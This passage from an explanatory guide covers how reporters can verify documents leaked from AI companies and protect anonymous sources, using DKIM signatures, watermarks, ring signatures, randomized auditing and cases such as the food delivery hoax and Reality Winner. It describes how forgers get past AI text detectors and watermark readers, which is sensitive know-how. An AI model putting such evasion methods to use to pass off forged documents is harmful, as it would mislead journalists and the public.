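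The reporter can also compare the memo with documents that Larkfield is known to have produced, such as exhibits from a lawsuit. The most useful details are those a forger wouldn't think to copy, such as how the team numbers its drafts. But a forger's chatbot can also use anything public, so an unpublished document from another source that the newsroom has already verified makes a much better comparison.

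Metadata is risky for the source. If the tester opens the memo, fixes a typo and saves it, Word may record the tester as the last person to change it. That could expose the tester and give Larkfield grounds to say somebody tampered with the file.

### AI detectors and watermarks

AI detectors estimate whether a machine produced a text or image. This doesn't establish whether a document is authentic, because people at AI companies also use AI to write genuine memos.

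Desai and colleagues showed in tests that language models can now recognise AI-written text very accurately. Suppose a detector misses 3% of AI-generated texts and wrongly flags 0.01% of human ones, and chatbots write 60% of Larkfield's genuine memos and 95% of forged ones. If this detector flags a memo, a reporter who was 50% sure it was genuine should still be 39% sure. A more accurate detector would barely change that figure, because AI writes so many of the genuine memos.

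Forgers can also get a fake memo past a text detector by writing it themselves or by testing drafts on the same detector until one passes. Image detectors have a similar weakness. If a forger photographs a fake memo on a screen, a detector can correctly classify the photograph as real even though the memo is fake.

Watermark readers look for a signal that an AI tool deliberately added. Google's SynthID changes images in ways people can't see, and in text it slightly shifts the model's choice of words. In a simplified text watermark, a secret key divides the possible next words into two equal groups at each step, and the model favours one group. An unmarked text of 200 words would contain about 100 favoured words. If it contains 130, it is almost certainly marked, because fewer than one unmarked text in 10,000 would score that high by chance. A 20-word chat message with 13 favoured words has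 the same proportion, but about 13% of unmarked messages of that length would score at least that high. Rewording a text also weakens the signal, because it replaces many of the chosen words.

A watermark can expose a forgery, as when a SynthID reader exposed the fake employee badge in the hoax about a food delivery company. But it shows only that an AI tool made or edited the file. If the tester used an AI photo editor to remove their reflection from a picture of a genuine memo, the picture could carry a watermark. Somebody who wanted to discredit the leak could also run the picture through an AI editor on purpose and circulate the marked copy.

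The absence of a watermark is only weak evidence that a document is genuine. SynthID readers detect only SynthID marks, and a forger can use a model that doesn't add them, or no AI at all. Suppose 99% of genuine memos and 90% of forged ones have no watermark. The likelihood ratio is then 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, so finding no watermark raises the probability that a memo is genuine from 50% to 52%.

As with anonymous tips, a reporter should avoid uploading a confidential memo to an outside company's detector.

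### How proof can expose the source

The details that help a reporter confirm a document often help the company find the leaker. Suppose Osei's email went to the contractor and three members of the release team. A reporter with the recipient list can ask the other recipients whether they got the same message, but the list also narrows Larkfield's suspects from 1,000 employees to a handful.

Companies can also plant identifying marks. Suppose Larkfield writes a memo with ten places where either of two phrases would do, such as "will not run" and "won't run". Those choices allow 1,024 versions, enough to give each of its 1,000 employees a unique one. A newspaper that quotes a passage containing two of the choices leaves the company with about 250 suspects, and printing the whole memo leaves it with one. A chatbot can now produce the variations in seconds.

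Other marks are harder to see. A company can hide them in the spacing between words or in invisible characters, and some colour printers add faint yellow dots that encode the printer's serial number and the time. Retyping the memo removes these marks but not the variations in wording. Paraphrasing it removes many of those as well. If two sources send the same memo, the reporter can compare the copies for differences.

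A hidden mark is also good evidence that the document is genuine, but usually only the company can read it. Larkfield could therefore know that a leaked memo was real, and even whose copy it was, while telling reporters it could not confirm the memo's authenticity.

Redaction protects the source by removing some of this evidence. If the tester blacks out the To line of Osei's email and the server signed that line, the signature check fails. Stripping the metadata removes the template and editing history. A newsroom with the complete file can check it privately and publish a paraphrase, but readers then have to trust the newsroom. If the tester redacts the file before sending it, the newsroom can't check the missing parts either.

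Cryptography offers a partial solution. ZK Email uses an email's DKIM signature to prove facts about the email while keeping parts of it private. In principle, the tester could prove that Larkfield's server signed an email containing a particular sentence without revealing the recipient. The proof would still depend on the strength of Larkfield's DKIM key. The sentence could also identify the tester if Larkfield had worded it differently in each copy.

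### Batches that mix real and forged documents

Schneier's worry about one fake email among thousands of real ones is hard to address by sampling. If a leak contained 10,000 Larkfield messages, ten of them forged, a reporter who picked 100 at random would have about a one-in-ten chance of picking at least one forgery. For a 95% chance, the reporter would have to pick about 2,600, and would still have to recognise the forgery.

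Checking every signature isn't enough if some genuine messages are unsigned, because a forger would put the fakes among those and every signed message would still pass. It is better to start with the messages the story depends on. If there are three, the reporter should verify each one, however many of the others have passed.

| Check | What a good result proves | How a forger could get one | What could expose the source |
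| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DKIM signature | The domain's server signed this content | Break a short key, use a published one or take over an account | Headers and recipient list |
| Web-page proof | The site served this text | Edit the page first or work with the notary | Time of the visit, access logs |
| Trusted timestamp | The file existed by that time | Timestamp a fake | When the source had the file |
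| Content credentials | A supporting device or program signed this file | Photograph a fake memo | Device, time or account name |
| Metadata | The file's details fit its supposed history | Edit a genuine file | Names of people who edited it |
| Comparison with genuine documents | The style and format match | Copy a genuine memo | Marks or wording unique to one copy |
| AI text detector | A human probably wrote the words | Write by hand or redraft until it passes | The document, if the reporter uploads it |
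| Watermark reader | The reader found no mark it recognises | Use a tool that adds no mark | The document, if the reporter uploads it |

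## Proving that an anonymous source works at the company

A reporter can have a Larkfield memo that passes every technical check and still not know whether the sender works there. The sender could show a staff badge, but that would reveal their identity. Several methods let the sender prove that they belong to a group, such as Larkfield's staff, without revealing which member they are.

### A lawyer who vouches for the source

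The simplest method does not use Larkfield's systems. The tester shows a lawyer a passport and a payslip, and the lawyer tells the reporter that the client works at Larkfield. The lawyer can be as specific as the tester wants, for example by adding that the client attended the release meeting.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires anonymous tipsters to have a lawyer to be eligible for a financial award, according to its *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the tipster signs the SEC's form under penalty of perjury and gives it to the lawyer. The lawyer submits the information and certifies that they have verified the tipster's identity and reviewed the form. According to the National Law Review, the lawyer verifies the tipster's identity by checking a valid government ID, such as a passport or driver's license.

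An anonymous tip filed with the SEC through a lawyer doesn't prove that the tipster works at the company. The SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* says that a tipster doesn't have to work there, so the lawyer only has to check the client's identity. Still, a real person has signed the form and could be prosecuted for lying, which should deter most people who would otherwise have a chatbot write 50 tips. A source who wants the lawyer to vouch for their job has to ask for that separately, and the lawyer should keep in mind that AI can forge payslips.

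The tester, like any tipster, must also disclose their identity to the SEC before it pays them an award, under the rule in FindLaw's *Confidentiality of submissions*.

### Ring signatures

If a lawyer vouches for the source, readers have to trust the lawyer, and the lawyer knows the source's name. *How to Leak a Secret*, by Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, describes a digital signature that avoids both problems, called a ring signature. It shows that one member of a chosen group signed a message, but not which one.

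Suppose the tester wants to sign a report as one of five people on Larkfield's release team. As in the earlier toy version of RSA, each of the five has a public number and a secret one. Anyone can cube a number, divide the result by a member's public number and keep the remainder. Only that member can work backwards from a remainder to the number that produces it. A valid signature contains five numbers, one for each member, whose remainders add up to the report's fingerprint, which is 91 in this example.

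1. The tester picks a random number for each of the four colleagues and works out the remainders. They add up to 87.
2. The tester's own remainder therefore has to be 4.
3. The tester uses their secret number, 7, to work backwards from 4 to 16, with the same sum as in the earlier example.
4. The tester sends the report with all five numbers.

| Member | Public number | Number in the signature | Remainder |
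| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brandt | 51 | 11 | 5 |
| Osei | 55 | 23 | 12 |
| The tester | 33 | 16 | 4 |
| Lind | 69 | 8 | 29 |
| Mori | 85 | 31 | 41 |
| Total | | | 91 |

A reporter can repeat the sums and confirm the total. Somebody had to work backwards for at least one member to make it come out right. But any of the five could have produced these same numbers by picking the other four at random, so the signature gives Larkfield no reason to suspect the tester more than Osei. (Real schemes use far longer keys and combine the remainders in a way that is harder to cheat than addition.)

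Rivest and colleagues point out that the tester doesn't need the other members' approval or help. This is convenient for the tester, but Brandt may have to answer questions about a report they knew nothing about.

The reporter needs to know that the five public numbers belong to Larkfield employees, because a forger who supplied the list could have made up all five. *YouChoose*, by Varshney, Agrawal and Jhanwar, concludes that ring signatures require a trusted directory of keys, and therefore the organisation's cooperation. GitHub, a site where engineers share code, publishes its users' public keys, which may partly solve this problem at AI companies. The reporter would still have to confirm which accounts belong to Larkfield staff, and the ring could include only people who have a key on GitHub.

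A newspaper can publish an ordinary ring signature for its readers to check. Naor's *Deniable Ring Authentication* describes a version that convinces the recipient but gives them no way to convince anyone else. The deniable version protects the source better if someone steals the reporter's files, but readers have to trust the newspaper that the source works at the company.

### Proving control of a work email account

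Few employees have a signing key that outsiders can look up, but nearly all have a work email account. An employee can use that account to make a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is "I can log in to an account at larkfield.com."

Aztec's *StealthNote* describes a working app that lets people prove they have a company email account without revealing who they are. When someone signs in with a Google account, Google issues a signed token that contains their name and email address. StealthNote gets a hash of the user's message included in the token. Giving the token to a reporter would prove that a Larkfield account holder wrote the message, but would also identify them. Instead, a program in the user's browser checks Google's signature and produces a proof that the check succeeded, which reveals the message's hash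 and the email domain. The name, the address and Google's signature never leave the user's device.

StealthNote works without Larkfield's cooperation, but only if Larkfield uses Google for its staff accounts. Larkfield's administrators may be able to see which outside services employees have signed in to. If only one person signed in to StealthNote that week, the administrators could identify the source even though the proof hides their name. *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* adds that Aztec checks the proofs and hosts the posts itself, so it could censor them.

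YouChoose, the method that Varshney and colleagues propose, doesn't depend on Google. In its basic form it works like this:

1. The tester connects to Larkfield's mail server through the reporter's computer, which passes on the encrypted traffic but can't read it.
2. The tester sends two emails from their work account to another account they own.
3. The reporter's computer chooses one at random and blocks the other.
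4. The tester checks which email arrived and tells the reporter.

Someone without a Larkfield account can't send either email, so they have to guess, and they will be right half the time. Their chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. The full version has a much smaller chance of error with a single email and adds about a second to sending it.

On the mail server, this looks like someone sending an ordinary email, except that the connection comes from the reporter's internet address instead of the tester's. Varshney and colleagues assume that the server can't detect the method from that address, but it might if the address belongs to a well-known newspaper. The method also fails if Larkfield blocks email connections from outside its own network.

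Both methods prove that the source controls a company email account, but not that the source is an employee. Contractors often have these accounts, and some former employees still have theirs because nobody has closed them. Neither method shows that the account holder has a job connected to the safety tests.

### Leaking in a conversation that everyone can see

Agrikola, Couteau and Maier, in *Anonymous Whistleblowing over Authenticated Channels*, asked whether a source could leak a message by hiding it in a group conversation where everyone knows who wrote what. The other participants would chat as usual, unaware of the leak. Anyone could later extract the message from the whole conversation, but nobody could tell who had put it there. If only Larkfield employees could post in the conversation, the leak would prove that its source was one of them.

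In a simple version of the problem, the tester wants to leak a single "yes" or "no" while one colleague chats innocently. A reader can decode each person's message as a yes or a no, with the tester's giving the true answer and the colleague's a random one. If the two match, the reader accepts that answer, and if they differ, the reader flips a coin. The reader will be right 75% of the time. But an investigator who knows the true answer can identify the tester whenever the messages differ and guess when they match, so the investigator will also be right about who the tester is 75% of the time.

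Sending more messages can't fix this completely. Agrikola et al. proved that no protocol of practical length can both deliver the message almost every time and hide the sender almost perfectly. In their attack, the attacker replaces each person's last message with random noise and checks which replacement damages the hidden message more. A colleague who isn't the source was sending noise to begin with, so replacing their message makes no difference. The attacker then repeats this with each earlier message, back to the first.

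They also designed a weaker scheme that hides the sender only from investigators with limited computing power. The computation needed to defeat it grows with the square of the number of rounds of messages, and the scheme relies on an idealised way of scrambling software. They call the work purely theoretical. Quach, Tyner and Wichs later proved further limits in *Lower Bounds on Anonymous Whistleblowing* (2023). For now, a source who wants strong anonymity has to trust somebody, such as the organisations that run the servers carrying the message.

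### Why small groups give little cover

Each member of a ring of five has a 20% chance of being the source, before Larkfield considers any other evidence. If Larkfield sees in its logs that only two of the five opened the release checklist, the chance for each of those two rises to 50%. A ring of xAI's safety team would have given a source almost no protection because the team was so small.

The tester could instead use a ring of all 1,000 employees, which would hide their identity far better. But 995 of those employees aren't on the release team and may know nothing about the missing test, so a signature from the smaller ring is better evidence that the source knows what happened.

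Changing rings between reports is also risky. Suppose the tester signs one report using a ring made up of the release team, and a later one using a ring made up of the safety team, under the same codename. Larkfield can work out that the source belongs to both teams, which may leave only one person. Using the same ring each time avoids this, as long as nobody in it leaves the company between reports.

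### Blurring reports to protect informants

Even a perfectly anonymous report can expose the tester once a regulator acts on it, for example by inspecting Larkfield a week after the release meeting.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses a game between a regulator, a manager who may misbehave and an employee who could report it. The manager threatens to punish the employee if the regulator intervenes. If the regulator acts on every report and never acts without one, the manager can infer from any intervention that the employee reported. The employee therefore keeps quiet, and the regulator learns nothing. To receive any reports, the regulator has to respond to them less predictably.

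Suppose Larkfield's managers think there is a 10% chance that the tester has reported them. If the regulator inspects only after a report from the tester, a visit makes them certain that the tester reported them. If the regulator inspects after half of such reports, and 20% of the time when there is no report, a visit raises their suspicion only to 22%. The threat of punishment also becomes less effective, because the managers might punish the tester after a random inspection even if the tester had said nothing. But the regulator now ignores half of the true reports and spends time on inspections when there was no report.

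*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested a related idea in phone surveys of 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. For some workers, the survey recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker said, so a supervisor who saw a complaint couldn't know whether the worker had made it. Compared with asking directly, this increased reports of physical harassment by 290% (from 1.5% of workers), sexual harassment by 271% (from 1.8%) and threats by 45% (from 9.9%).

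An older method asks people to roll a die in private and say "yes" if certain numbers come up. Boudreau and colleagues explain that frightened people tend to ignore the die and say "no", which removes the cover for everybody else. Recording these "yes" answers automatically prevents this. But it also protects workers who lie, so some of the extra complaints could be false.

Blurred complaints can still be used to estimate how many workers wanted to complain. Suppose the survey automatically records complaints for 200 of 1,000 workers, and 40 of the other 800 complain. Anyone who knows the method can subtract the 200 automatic complaints from the total of 240 and estimate that 40 in 800, or 5%, of workers wanted to complain. About 10 of the 200 would have complained anyway, so only about 50 of the 240 complaints are sincere. A manager or an investigator looking at any one complaint should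 therefore think there is about a 21% chance that the worker meant it, so making a report more deniable also makes it weaker evidence on its own.

Averaging reports works well for harassment, which may affect hundreds of workers, but badly for a skipped safety test that only five people know about, because there are too few reports.

### A mathematical limit on what the company can learn

*Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) quantifies this kind of protection. In its model, an auditor, such as a regulator or an AI safety institute, receives confidential reports about several companies and repeatedly chooses one to audit. The adversary is the audited company, which knows how the auditor chooses, sees every choice and knows about every report except one. It tries to work out whether anyone filed that report.

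The guarantee is that filing one extra report changes the probability of any set of audit histories by at most δ (delta). If δ is 10%, a company whose method detects a report 5% of the time when none was filed can detect a real one at most 15% of the time. Its chance of correctly guessing whether the tester filed the report can rise by at most δ/2, from 50% to 55%. The limit grows with each report the same person files. After four reports, the company might be right 70% of the time about whether the tester had filed them.

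The auditor could achieve this by usually ignoring the reports and picking a company at random. Richter and Kusner prove that this method is nearly useless. With 50 companies and δ at 10%, the auditor would pick the most-reported company at most 12% of the time, even if it had a thousand reports against it. Always picking at random would select that company 2% of the time.

Their own method adds random noise to the counts instead:

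1. The auditor keeps a separate count of reports about each company since its last audit.
2. The auditor adds random noise to every count.
3. The auditor audits the company with the highest noisy count.
4. That company's count goes back to zero, with fresh noise.

A large enough lead in reports can now overcome the noise. The table shows a simple case, using the published noise levels for 1,000 audit decisions. In this case, the auditor resets the counts for Larkfield and one rival, and Larkfield then receives more reports than the rival.

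| δ | Company's best chance of detecting one report, starting from 50% | Chance of auditing Larkfield if it leads by 1 report | By 10 reports | By 20 reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 52.5% | 52% | 69% | 84% |
| 10% | 55% | 54% | 84% | 98% |
| 20% | 60% | 58% | 98% | over 99.9% |

With δ at 10%, one report raises the chance of an audit only from 50% to 54%. That may be too little for a tester trying to stop an imminent release. If a regulator received only about 16 reports, the number of press disclosures on AIWI's list, the noise would often obscure them.

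Richter and Kusner's approach limits what a company can infer but, unlike Chassang and Padró i Miquel's, doesn't model threats or whether an employee would feel safe enough to report. It also relies on the auditor to keep the original reports secret, whereas the blurred answers in the garment survey protect a worker even if the records leak.

The guarantee also holds only on average. With δ at 10%, the definition would permit a system that fully exposed one report in ten and revealed nothing about the rest. The noise that Richter and Kusner use spreads the risk more evenly, but a small δ doesn't by itself rule out a source being fully exposed.

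They tested the method only in simulations because they couldn't get data from real audits. They also warn that the method can't prevent exposure through access logs or an overly narrow audit. If the auditor arrives at Larkfield and immediately asks for the version 4.2 checklist, having chosen Larkfield at random no longer protects anyone.

### What a genuine employee can still get wrong

Proof of employment shuts out forgers who have never worked at Larkfield, which matters most when fakes are easy to make. But it doesn't stop an employee from asking a chatbot for a fake memo, and employees are better at forgery than outsiders because they know the project names and have real memos to copy. If the tester puts a ring signature on a memo, the signature shows that a member of the ring vouched for the file, not that Larkfield produced it.

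The company's managers and security staff are employees too, so proof of employment can't rule out a fake that the company planted to discredit later leaks.

An honest employee can also be wrong. A ring signature on the tester's note about the release meeting would be just as valid if Brandt had misunderstood the head of research.

Finally, an employee can lend or sell their credentials, and a thief can steal them. Anyone who can sign in to the employee's account can pass StealthNote's check, and anyone who holds the employee's secret key can produce a valid ring signature. A lawyer who meets the client in person is harder to fool, since the client has to match the photograph in the passport. A reporter could reasonably prefer the lawyer's word to a cryptographic proof, particularly if the lawyer has asked the client how they know about the missing test.

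## How journalists verify a leak before publishing

Most leaks reach a newsroom without a lawyer or cryptographic proof to support them. The reporter has a file from a stranger and limited time to check it before a competitor publishes.

### The food delivery hoax

In early January 2026, a new Reddit account called Trowaway_whistleblow posted what looked like a confession by a software engineer at an unnamed food delivery company. The supposed engineer said the company slowed ordinary deliveries so that paid priority orders would look faster, gave each driver a "desperation score", and hid the best-paid orders from drivers who had shown they would accept bad ones. The post got 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X got more than 36 million views.

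Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* is a first-hand account by Casey Newton, the technology newsletter's founder, who badly wanted the story. He contacted the poster, who replied on Signal nine minutes later. When Newton asked for proof of identity, the poster sent a photo of an Uber Eats staff badge with the name blurred out. The next morning the poster sent an 18-page paper, marked "Confidential" on every page and apparently from a behavioural economics team at Uber. Its charts and formulas described the AI system behind the desperation score. The paper fooled Newton at first because it resembled many AI papers he had read, and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense.

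The poster then said that other reporters had the paper too, and asked when Newton would publish. Newton did have competition. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* quotes a reporter at Hard Reset who had also exchanged Signal messages with the poster. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* reports that The Verge also received an image of a staff badge.

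Newton asked whether any current or former colleagues could help him understand the paper, and the poster replied, "Not really." Newton uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini to check for a SynthID watermark, and the result indicated that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of it. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the poster said goodbye, then deleted the Signal account a few hours later. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company also read the paper for Newton and found mistakes. The engineer said that real companies run experiments and describe the results in narrow documents, and that they don't write down plans for exploiting people and evading regulators.

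### Which checks a better forger would pass

The badge and the paper nearly fooled Newton. He thought the badge looked plausible, and he admits that for most of his career he would have found the paper highly credible, because nobody would have spent so long on a prank.

The SynthID check worked only because the forger had used a Google tool. The Verge also ran the post and the badge through AI detectors and chatbots, which flagged both as probably machine-made. This proves little about the post, because honest sources use chatbots too. Chatbot use could also explain why the poster's spelling was much worse in the Signal chat than on Reddit.

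Having an engineer read a leaked document would probably catch more forgeries than checking it for a watermark, but this forgery was easy to spot. The paper supported every claim in the Reddit post, including some unrelated to its subject, and ended by proposing to listen to drivers through their phones. A more careful forger would have a chatbot imitate genuine engineering papers and produce three dull pages that support one claim.

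A source's refusal to name a colleague the reporter can call is only modest evidence of forgery. Suppose 95% of forgers refuse, but so do half of genuine sources, who fear that the colleague would report the call. A reporter who was 50% sure that a source was genuine should still be 34% sure after a refusal. Naming a colleague doesn't prove that a source is genuine either, since a forger could pose as the colleague using a second phone.

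One check needed no documents. According to Restaurant Business, Harry Campbell, who founded a website called The Rideshare Guy, pointed out that customers who pay for priority are guaranteed to get their food first when a driver carries several orders. So the fee buys a real benefit, contrary to what the post implied, though a company could still provide that benefit and slow down everyone else's order. Anyone who knew the industry could have raised this objection on the first day. But Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, notes that some news outlets gave the allegations credibility before reporters exposed the hoax.

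Nobody has established why the forger did it. Hard Reset's reporter thought the aim was to defame Uber Eats, while Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter about digital deception, told Newton that he assumed it was a prank.

### The order of the checks

By his own account, Newton was seeing the paper as a smoking gun before he had established who sent it. A safer procedure starts with the source:

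1. Establish who the source is and how they had access to the material.
2. Ask for details that only an insider could know.
3. Find a second person who does not depend on the first.
4. Give technical passages to an expert.
5. Check dates, names and events against outside records.
6. Put the specific claims to the company.
7. Decide what to publish and how to describe the remaining doubt.

A reporter can complete the first five steps without the company learning of the leak, as long as everyone the reporter talks to keeps quiet. The sixth step alerts the company, and the reporter can't undo that. The reporter can run the technical file checks as soon as the file arrives, since most of them involve nobody else.

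### Questioning the source

Media Helping Media's *Quick Guide*, a checklist for handling leaks, also starts with the source's identity and tells reporters to examine the source's motives. For a company document, the reporter should ask where the file was stored, why the source had access to it and who else did. A forger can answer all of these questions, but each answer gives the reporter something to check.

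Sometimes the source can show the reporter the original. In The Intercept (2023), the journalist Micah Lee describes how a volunteer for WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, sent him 11,000 private Twitter messages between its supporters. They came as a saved web page, which anybody could have edited. With the volunteer's consent, Lee logged in to her Twitter account, saw what looked like the same messages and downloaded a second copy to compare. Only a Twitter insider could have planted fake messages in the account, and doing so would have been hard.

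This worked because Twitter was independent of both the source and WikiLeaks. Larkfield's release checklist is stored on Larkfield's own systems, and a reporter who logged in with the tester's password would probably break the law and leave a record. The tester could scroll through the live checklist on a video call instead, but a forger could build a convincing copy of the page.

The reporter should ask for insider details without supplying them. "Who was at the meeting?" is a better question than "Was Osei at the meeting?", which gives a forger a name. It also helps to ask about things that don't support the accusation, such as which tests Larkfield ran properly, or who argued against the tester and why. A forger prepares evidence for the accusation, as the delivery hoaxer did.

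### A second person

The second person has to know the fact independently. If two people heard about the missing test from Brandt, the reporter has only one source. Having the same file at several newsrooms doesn't help either. Platformer and Hard Reset both got the delivery paper from the same stranger.

The reporter should therefore choose the second person, rather than accept one the source suggests, and should start with an open question such as "How did testing go before the last release?" Showing the document first invites the person to agree with it. It also lets them see exactly what has leaked, and they may feel obliged to tell the company.

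### Experts and the Killian documents

In September 2004 the CBS programme *60 Minutes Wednesday* reported on President George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard, relying on memos that seemed to come from the files of Jerry Killian, Bush's late commander. CBS could not authenticate the memos, and Newton counts them among the forgeries that have fooled reporters.

CBS had consulted four experts, but it had only photocopies to show them. In its response to an independent review, CBS (2005) conceded that all four had warned that nobody could authenticate the documents from copies. Two of them raised objections, which the programme discounted. Only one had tentatively authenticated anything, a single signature. The people vetting the report never heard any of this, because the producer had assured them that she had ample expert support. According to PBS (2005), the independent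 reviewers partly blamed great deference to the producer and the news anchor.

Before paying for an expert, a reporter should ask the source for the original file, because copies lose evidence the expert could examine. A screenshot of an email lacks the digital signature and metadata, just as a photocopy of a paper document loses the ink, the paper and the pressure of the pen.

To make sure the experts' doubts are passed on, each expert can write a sentence or two on what they could not determine, and the reporter can forward it unedited to whoever approves the story. With a technical AI document, the expert usually needs only the relevant passage, without project names. The reporter can also ask what the expert would expect to see there that is missing, because a forger with a chatbot is more likely to leave out something real than to include something absurd.

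### Outside records and the Macron emails

Outside records are most useful when a forger would not have thought to match them. In 2021 a hacker sent Lee the records of 255,000 patients of telehealth companies working with America's Frontline Doctors, an anti-vaccine group. Lee opened his own account on one company's website and found that it asked for exactly the information in the records. That showed the format was right, but the patients could still have been invented.

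He then checked the email addresses of the 72,000 paying patients against an unrelated leak from Gab, a social network popular with opponents of vaccines. Several addresses appeared in both. Some of those people had posted publicly on Gab about their treatment, and their posts matched the records. About a month after a consultation, one patient wrote that the drugs had finally arrived. To fake this, a forger would have had to base patient records on real Gab users without knowing whether a reporter would check there.

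Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic, could have used a simpler version of this check when US officials accidentally added him to a group chat about military strikes in March 2025. For journalists in his position, Poynter (2025) suggests contacting someone in the chat or on their staff, and comparing the messages with known facts, such as a political event in Michigan that the vice president had mentioned. A match with a public schedule is weaker evidence than confirmation by phone, because a forger can read the schedule too.

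Verifying some documents in a leak does not verify the rest, as the leak of emails from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign showed. On 5 May 2017, two days before the final vote and hours before a 44-hour media blackout, someone released 15 gigabytes of data, including 21,075 emails, that hackers had stolen from people around Macron. According to *The “Macron Leaks” Operation* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2019), the originals contained nothing incriminating, so the hackers altered some of them. One fake message hinted that Macron used cocaine.

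WikiLeaks promoted the leak that evening and argued that fabricating all of it would not be "economically feasible". That was probably correct, but the hackers only needed to fabricate a few lines.

Genuine files can also mislead. One folder's name suggested new material about Macron from May 2017, but the documents inside were about other people and dated from 2002, when Macron was a 25-year-old student. The folder was enough to start a rumour that he was working with the Islamic State. Checking the files for tampering would not have caught the problem, because only the folder's name was false.

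Macron's campaign complained that people had mixed real documents with fakes to sow "doubt and misinformation" (Fortune, 2017). But its digital chief, Mounir Mahjoubi, also said that his team had fed the hackers fake documents to waste their time. In remarks quoted by emptywheel (2017), he listed false emails written by the campaign among the contents of the leak. A company that expects leaks could plant decoys in the same way, so a reporter should verify the specific sentence the story depends on, even when the file plainly came from inside the company.

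### Asking the company: The Intercept and Reality Winner

In May 2017 The Intercept received by post a secret report from the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, about Russian attempts to hack American voting systems. The sender was anonymous even to the newsroom. FBI agent Justin Garrick (2017), in *Application for a Search Warrant*, describes what happened when the journalists tried to verify it:

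- On 24 May a reporter texted photos of the report to a government contractor he knew and mentioned that the envelope had an Augusta, Georgia, postmark. The contractor thought the report was fake.
- On 30 May the newsroom contacted the agency and gave it a copy. An official confirmed that the report was real, according to a text that the reporter sent the contractor on 1 June.
- The agency saw creases in the pages, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out. Its records showed that six people had printed it.
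- One of the six, Reality Winner, had emailed the newsroom from a personal account to ask about a podcast transcript. The agency found the emails when it audited the six people's work computers. Winner lived in Augusta.
- On 1 June the contractor told the agency about the reporter's texts.

The FBI applied to search Winner's home on 3 June, two days before the story came out, so investigators had identified her through the newsroom's checks, not the published article. The contractor was also wrong to think the document was fake, so one knowledgeable person's belief that a document is fake does not prove that it is.

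In The Intercept (2017), the editor-in-chief wrote that the newsroom's practices had fallen short and that it should have taken greater precautions. She also said that checking material with the institution concerned carries some unavoidable risk. She seems right, because once the agency knew which report had leaked, it could use its own logs to find the six people who had printed it, even without the creases or the postmark.

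But a newsroom can often ask about the facts without handing over the document. A reporter could ask Larkfield whether it ran its biology test on version 4.2 before release, without mentioning a checklist. The company can then answer the accusation, though it can't confirm or dispute the document. Even this question may put the few people who know about the missing test under suspicion, so the reporter should warn the source before calling and agree on what to mention. The Intercept couldn't do that because it didn't know who its source was. A SecureDrop codename would have let the two exchange messages.

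The company needs enough time to look into the claim, so a call an hour before publication does little to test it. How much a denial should count is a separate problem.

### What to publish

Reporters also need to check the documents before posting them. GIJN's *Source Protection*, a checklist written after Winner's arrest, tells reporters to remove metadata, look for printer dots and unusual wording or spacing, and make sure redactions delete the text instead of covering it with a black box. It also advises them to consider whether individually harmless details could together identify someone, and whether the story needs the whole document.

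Lee recommends that a published story explain, at least briefly, why the journalists trust the material. If they could not authenticate it but want to publish anyway, they should say so. If a full explanation would expose someone, the newsroom can usually describe the kind of check it made without saying who helped.

Competition makes every step harder. Zacharia and Grotto, who wrote a newsroom playbook on hacked documents, observe that finding out where material came from takes time and conflicts with the instinct to publish first. Their playbook includes ways to shorten the delay. An editor can also decide in advance which checks a story must pass, so that nobody has to argue about them after a rival publishes.

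### A leaked safety evaluation

Suppose Larkfield releases version 5 of its model on 10 June with a system card, the report in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. The card says that version 5 solved 14 of the 40 exercises in Lockpick, an invented public test of hacking skill. A week later, a stranger sends a reporter a three-page internal evaluation dated 3 June. It says that version 5 solved 26 exercises, above Larkfield's safety limit of 20.

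The reporter can check much of this from a desk, but a forger can prepare for most of it from the same desk.

| Detail in the evaluation | What an outsider can check it against | How a forger could get it right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model name and release date | Larkfield's announcement | Read the announcement |
| Test name and number of exercises | The test's website | Read the website |
| Version 4's score, quoted for comparison | The version 4 system card | Copy the figure |
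| Safety limit of 20 | Larkfield's published safety policy, if it gives a number | Copy the policy |
| Names of the testers | Author lists and professional profiles | Copy the names |
| Version 5's score of 26 | A new run of the test on the public model | Run the test first, or guess |
| Internal run number and file location | A second insider | Invent them and hope nobody checks |

Matches in the first five rows are very weak evidence. A mismatch is more informative, though a tired tester can mistype a score. If the newsroom had received the file on 5 June, before the release date was announced, a correct date would have been real evidence of access.

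Forgers can also use published leaks as templates. In July 2017 the television host Rachel Maddow told viewers that someone had sent her team an apparently secret document about Russia and the Trump campaign. The Washington Examiner's *Rachel Maddow reveals ‘red hot’ Trump-Russia document likely a fake* reports that the document had typos, odd spacing and a pattern of dots similar to that on the NSA report The Intercept had published, and that Maddow concluded it was a fake. She thought the forger probably had access to secret material, but the Washington Free Beacon's *The Intercept* (2017) reports that Glenn Greenwald, an Intercept journalist, produced evidence that someone had made the document by altering the public copy. Anyone who downloaded that copy would also have had the dots, which normally point to a particular printer.

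Rerunning Lockpick is the most interesting check. If an outside expert gives version 5 the same exercises and it solves 25, the claim that it exceeds the limit looks sound, but the document could still be fake, because a forger could have run the test and typed in the result. If the public model solves only 12, the evaluation could still be accurate, because Larkfield may have tested a copy without the safeguards that make the public model refuse hacking requests.

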